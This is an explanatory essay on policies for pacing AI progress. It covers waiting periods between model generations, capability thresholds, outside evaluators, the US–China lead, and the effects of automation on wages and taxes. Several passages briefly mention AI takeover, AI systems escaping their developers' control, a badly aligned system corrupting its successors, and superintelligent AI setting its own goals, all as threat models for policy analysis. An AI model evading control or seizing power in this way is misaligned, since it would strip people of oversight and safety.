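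- submit models to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release
- give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, in a system similar to bank supervision
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later frontier models, except for safety work
- hold back models above certain capability thresholds until safety has improved to match

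A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest what they should be. He still opposes a complete halt, because he thinks it is infeasible, would mean losing great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

The same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that they want safeguards in place before AI crosses each of a series of thresholds. They argue that even an obedient system could be hard to control once people can't understand its decisions.

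Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI can advance, while OpenAI's proposal limits how capable it can become. A company could obey a speed limit for years and still build AI far beyond human ability. A capability limit would prevent that, but it requires a way to measure how far a machine exceeds a person, and no agreed scale exists.

Some politicians think neither proposal is enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

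### What a waiting period does to the loop

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. Ord showed that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, so even a short wait rules out a mathematical singularity. Progress could still be extremely fast.

Suppose the first turn of the loop takes a year, and each later turn takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the loop turns infinitely many times in two years. If the law adds a wait to every turn, and nothing happens during the wait, the number of completed turns is:

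| Time elapsed | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | infinite | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 years | | 52 | 12 | 8 |

If each turn doubles AI's ability, a 14-day wait allows a 67-million-fold rise in three years, and a 90-day wait allows a 16-fold rise. This example is extreme because it assumes that training time shrinks almost to nothing. If training a new model always took three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each turn by only about 15 percent, while a 90-day wait would double its length. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait, which would weaken its effect.

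Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, though he says the company may lengthen it over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

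A company might also avoid the proposed law's wait by improving its AI in many small steps, because the law covers only models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Ord lists other options, including a limit on how much capability may rise per month, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. A monthly limit would cover small steps, but regulators would need a reliable measure of capability.

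Generation time is easier to measure than intelligence. Regulators could require each laboratory to report how many days pass between finishing one model and finishing the next one, which the first helped to build. If that number kept falling, regulators would know this cycle was getting faster, even if nobody agreed on how intelligent the models were. Laboratories could report the number without revealing their research methods.

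### Company thresholds and outside evaluators

Anthropic's own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, link safety precautions to what the company's models can do. One threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which puts the company close to that threshold.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on whether the total pace of progress counts or only AI's contribution to it. The total pace has roughly doubled, but METR's rough estimates imply that AI alone multiplies it by only about 1.7. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, said the company's promised analysis of its own progress would cover where it stands against the policy.

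A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't, which is a good argument for outside evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. However, METR's earlier study showed that access isn't enough if the company can remove the evidence from the published report. Bank supervisors see confidential records too, but unlike these evaluators, they can order a bank to change what it does. Evaluators would have more influence if they could show everything they found to a regulator with similar powers, even if the public couldn't see it.

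### Whether slowing down only postpones the explosion

The economist Noah Smith argued in November 2026, on his blog Noahpinion, that slowing AI progress can do little about an intelligence explosion. If the explosion starts when AI reaches a certain level, slower progress only delays it. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require a complete halt, which he doesn't believe governments could achieve. He also expects human safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion starts, leaving superintelligent AI to decide its own goals.

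Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way. People don't call AI's recent leap in mathematics an intelligence explosion, but if progress continues at this rate, AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

The value of a delay depends on how much safety work remains. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and the methods to control it are five years away. Slowing AI development by a fifth would give researchers enough time. If the methods are 30 years away, dangerous AI would still arrive 22 years before them even if the pace were halved. Smith doesn't estimate how long the work would take, so he hasn't shown that a few extra years would be wasted.

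Pacing also has to slow dangerous capabilities more than it slows safety research. If AI does much of the work on both, a rule that slowed them equally would gain nothing. Amodei's exemption for safety work is therefore important, although companies and regulators may disagree about what it covers. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher.

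Extra time could help governments too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. AI can do little to shorten an election cycle or a treaty negotiation. The two years between 2028 and 2030 are a full term of the US House of Representatives, which could be enough time to pass a law and set up an agency.

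Ord gives several reasons why faster self-improvement would be more dangerous than steady progress. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or public understanding. A single badly aligned system could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between models would leave people no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones, and the leading developer could get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Ord's reasons are a good reply to much of Smith's second point. But Smith is right that steady progress can also lead to dangerous AI, so rules that apply only when progress accelerates wouldn't be enough.

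In the claim about postponement, Smith also assumes that pacing works only before the explosion starts. But a waiting period would still apply during the explosion and could greatly slow it, as long as the government can still enforce the law and AI systems haven't escaped their developers' control. Smith's argument is therefore much stronger against a temporary slowdown than against lasting limits on the research loop.

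### If only one country slows down

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink their lead over China but probably not eliminate it, although many people expect China to move ahead if American companies slow down. Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and may steal secrets, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

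This depends on how much Chinese companies would slow down. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) cites data showing that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, halving American companies' computing power would set them back by six months, provided it then grew as fast as before. If Chinese companies kept their current pace, the United States would lose nearly its whole lead.

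### Wages, taxes and ownership

Most of the policies that follow from a productivity explosion concern who gets the extra output. Korinek expects wages to fall and output to grow faster if machines can do all human work. His remedy is to give "a small sliver" of the rising output to workers whose labour has lost its value.

The sliver might not be small at first. In the scenario by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. If wages start at 60 percent of output, fully replacing the lost pay would take:

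| Output compared with the start | Years needed at 18 percent growth | Share of output needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 51% |
| Twice as large | 4 | 26% |
| Five times as large | 10 | 10% |
| Ten times as large | 14 | 5% |

If wages fell before output had grown much, the government would have to redistribute an enormous share of national income. In Korinek's fastest scenario, wages start to collapse in the third year. A government that expected this would need to have a system for paying people in place before the boom, because it might not have time to create one afterwards.

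A falling labour share could also reduce tax revenue. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 20 percent, revenue falls from 24 to 18 percent of national income. If total income doubles at the same time, the government still collects 50 percent more than before. Public finances are therefore most at risk if labour's share falls without a boom. American labour's share has recently reached a record low while productivity growth has stayed ordinary, so the problem can arise without an explosion.

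Higher taxes on capital could replace the revenue, but they might slow growth if owners would otherwise spend their profits on more machines. A tax on land is less likely to slow growth, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek expects land to become more valuable as machines become plentiful, so the tax might also raise more money over time.

In June, Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance usually pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. It fits one of Korinek's scenarios, in which a burst of automation lowers wages temporarily. If pay collapsed in every job, insurance would have to replace most people's income. Capital accounts, which give people investments, would become more useful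 as income moved from workers to owners, but only if the accounts were large enough to live on.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment, partly so that people can still afford what AI produces. They would also have the public govern AI as a commons, or shared resource, and would favour tools that help people over autonomous agents. This would slow both explosions, because people would remain part of every process, and would give up much of the potential growth. O'Neill and colleagues would accept that because they don't think rich countries should pursue growth for its own sake.

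They also support caps on resource use, because people tend to consume more when production becomes more efficient. A cap on energy and materials would probably slow robot factories much more than it would slow an intelligence explosion running on existing chips.

Korinek also lists education, political stability, competition, patents and relations between countries as challenges. Patents could become especially contentious if AI invents many new drugs, since a patent can keep a drug expensive even when it costs almost nothing to make. Weaker patents would spread the benefits faster, and strong ones might also be less necessary if invention becomes cheaper.

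### Preparations that suit both explosions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on aligning AI. They list ten "grand challenges" that rapid technological progress could bring. The table applies nine of them to each kind of explosion, leaving out unknown unknowns, the problems nobody has thought of yet.

| Challenge | In an intelligence explosion | In a productivity explosion |
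|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Systems far more capable than people might overpower them | AI would already run many factories and services |
| Highly destructive technologies | AI might invent new weapons | Factories could make drones and other known weapons in huge numbers |
| Concentration of power | A small group could control the most capable AI | Owners of machines might receive most of the income |
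| Lock-in of values | The goals of the first superintelligent systems might become permanent | The first owners might keep their advantage for generations |
| AI agents and digital minds | Some systems might deserve moral consideration | Companies might run millions of such systems as workers |
| Space governance | AI could quickly design better spacecraft | Robots could build and launch them in large numbers |
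| New competitive pressures | Laboratories might cut safety work to stay ahead | Countries might drop regulations to grow faster |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI might persuade people better than any human could | Persuasive messages would become very cheap |
| Abundance | New inventions might greatly improve lives | Cheap goods might do so, if people could afford them |

The two readings differ more in what causes the explosion than in how to prepare for it. A government that controlled an army of robots would no longer need soldiers willing to obey it, whether the robots came from a superintelligent designer or an ordinary automated factory, so a country would want laws about who may command them. Protection against engineered diseases and rules for dividing resources in space would also be useful under both readings.

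MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all these problems for future AI to solve. Some will arrive before AI is good enough to help, and some opportunities may disappear early. Countries will probably find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space before any one country can take most of those resources.

### Where the policies conflict

A government could speed up adoption and slow development at the same time by letting companies sell existing models freely while restricting how laboratories use new models for AI research. Amodei's waiting period would do this, because customers could start using a new model before its developer used it to improve the next one. ChinaTalk points out that delaying public release has the opposite effect, since companies can keep building while they hold a model back. Such delays would postpone the economic benefits without slowing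 capability growth, though they would give testers more time before the public could misuse the model.

The two goals conflict more over money and future products. Faster adoption brings AI companies more revenue, which they can spend on chips and research. A tax break for businesses that buy AI could therefore raise productivity but also speed up an intelligence explosion. Slower progress at the frontier would delay any medicine or robot that needs a better model than those already on sale.

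Competition law is another problem, because regulators may see an agreement between rival companies to hold back their products as an illegal pact, even when its purpose is safety. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises laboratories on reducing that risk. A law that applied to every company would make a private pact unnecessary. It would also reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, which OpenAI says it faced when it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September.

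Korinek notes that current laws require judges and company officers to be people, and that many medical and legal services need a human professional. He expects some of these professionals to become a "human veneer" that passes on what AI tells them. Removing these requirements could make services cheaper and increase output. But a human judge who can refuse an order also protects against a takeover, by AI or by other people, so governments should be more careful about letting AI replace judges than about letting it prepare tax returns.

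### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, planned to add more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

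A six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic normally advances at twice its old pace, it would still make about 1.8 times its old annual progress in a year when all progress stopped for six weeks. Despite the calls for pacing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

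The US government had mostly relied on voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports outside evaluation but isn't legally binding. The United States also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Congress may go further after Democrats take control in January 2027. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

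Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could win enough support from both parties. They include requiring companies to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, tightening export controls, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents to Congress. None of these would directly limit automated AI research, and none deals with falling wages or tax revenue.
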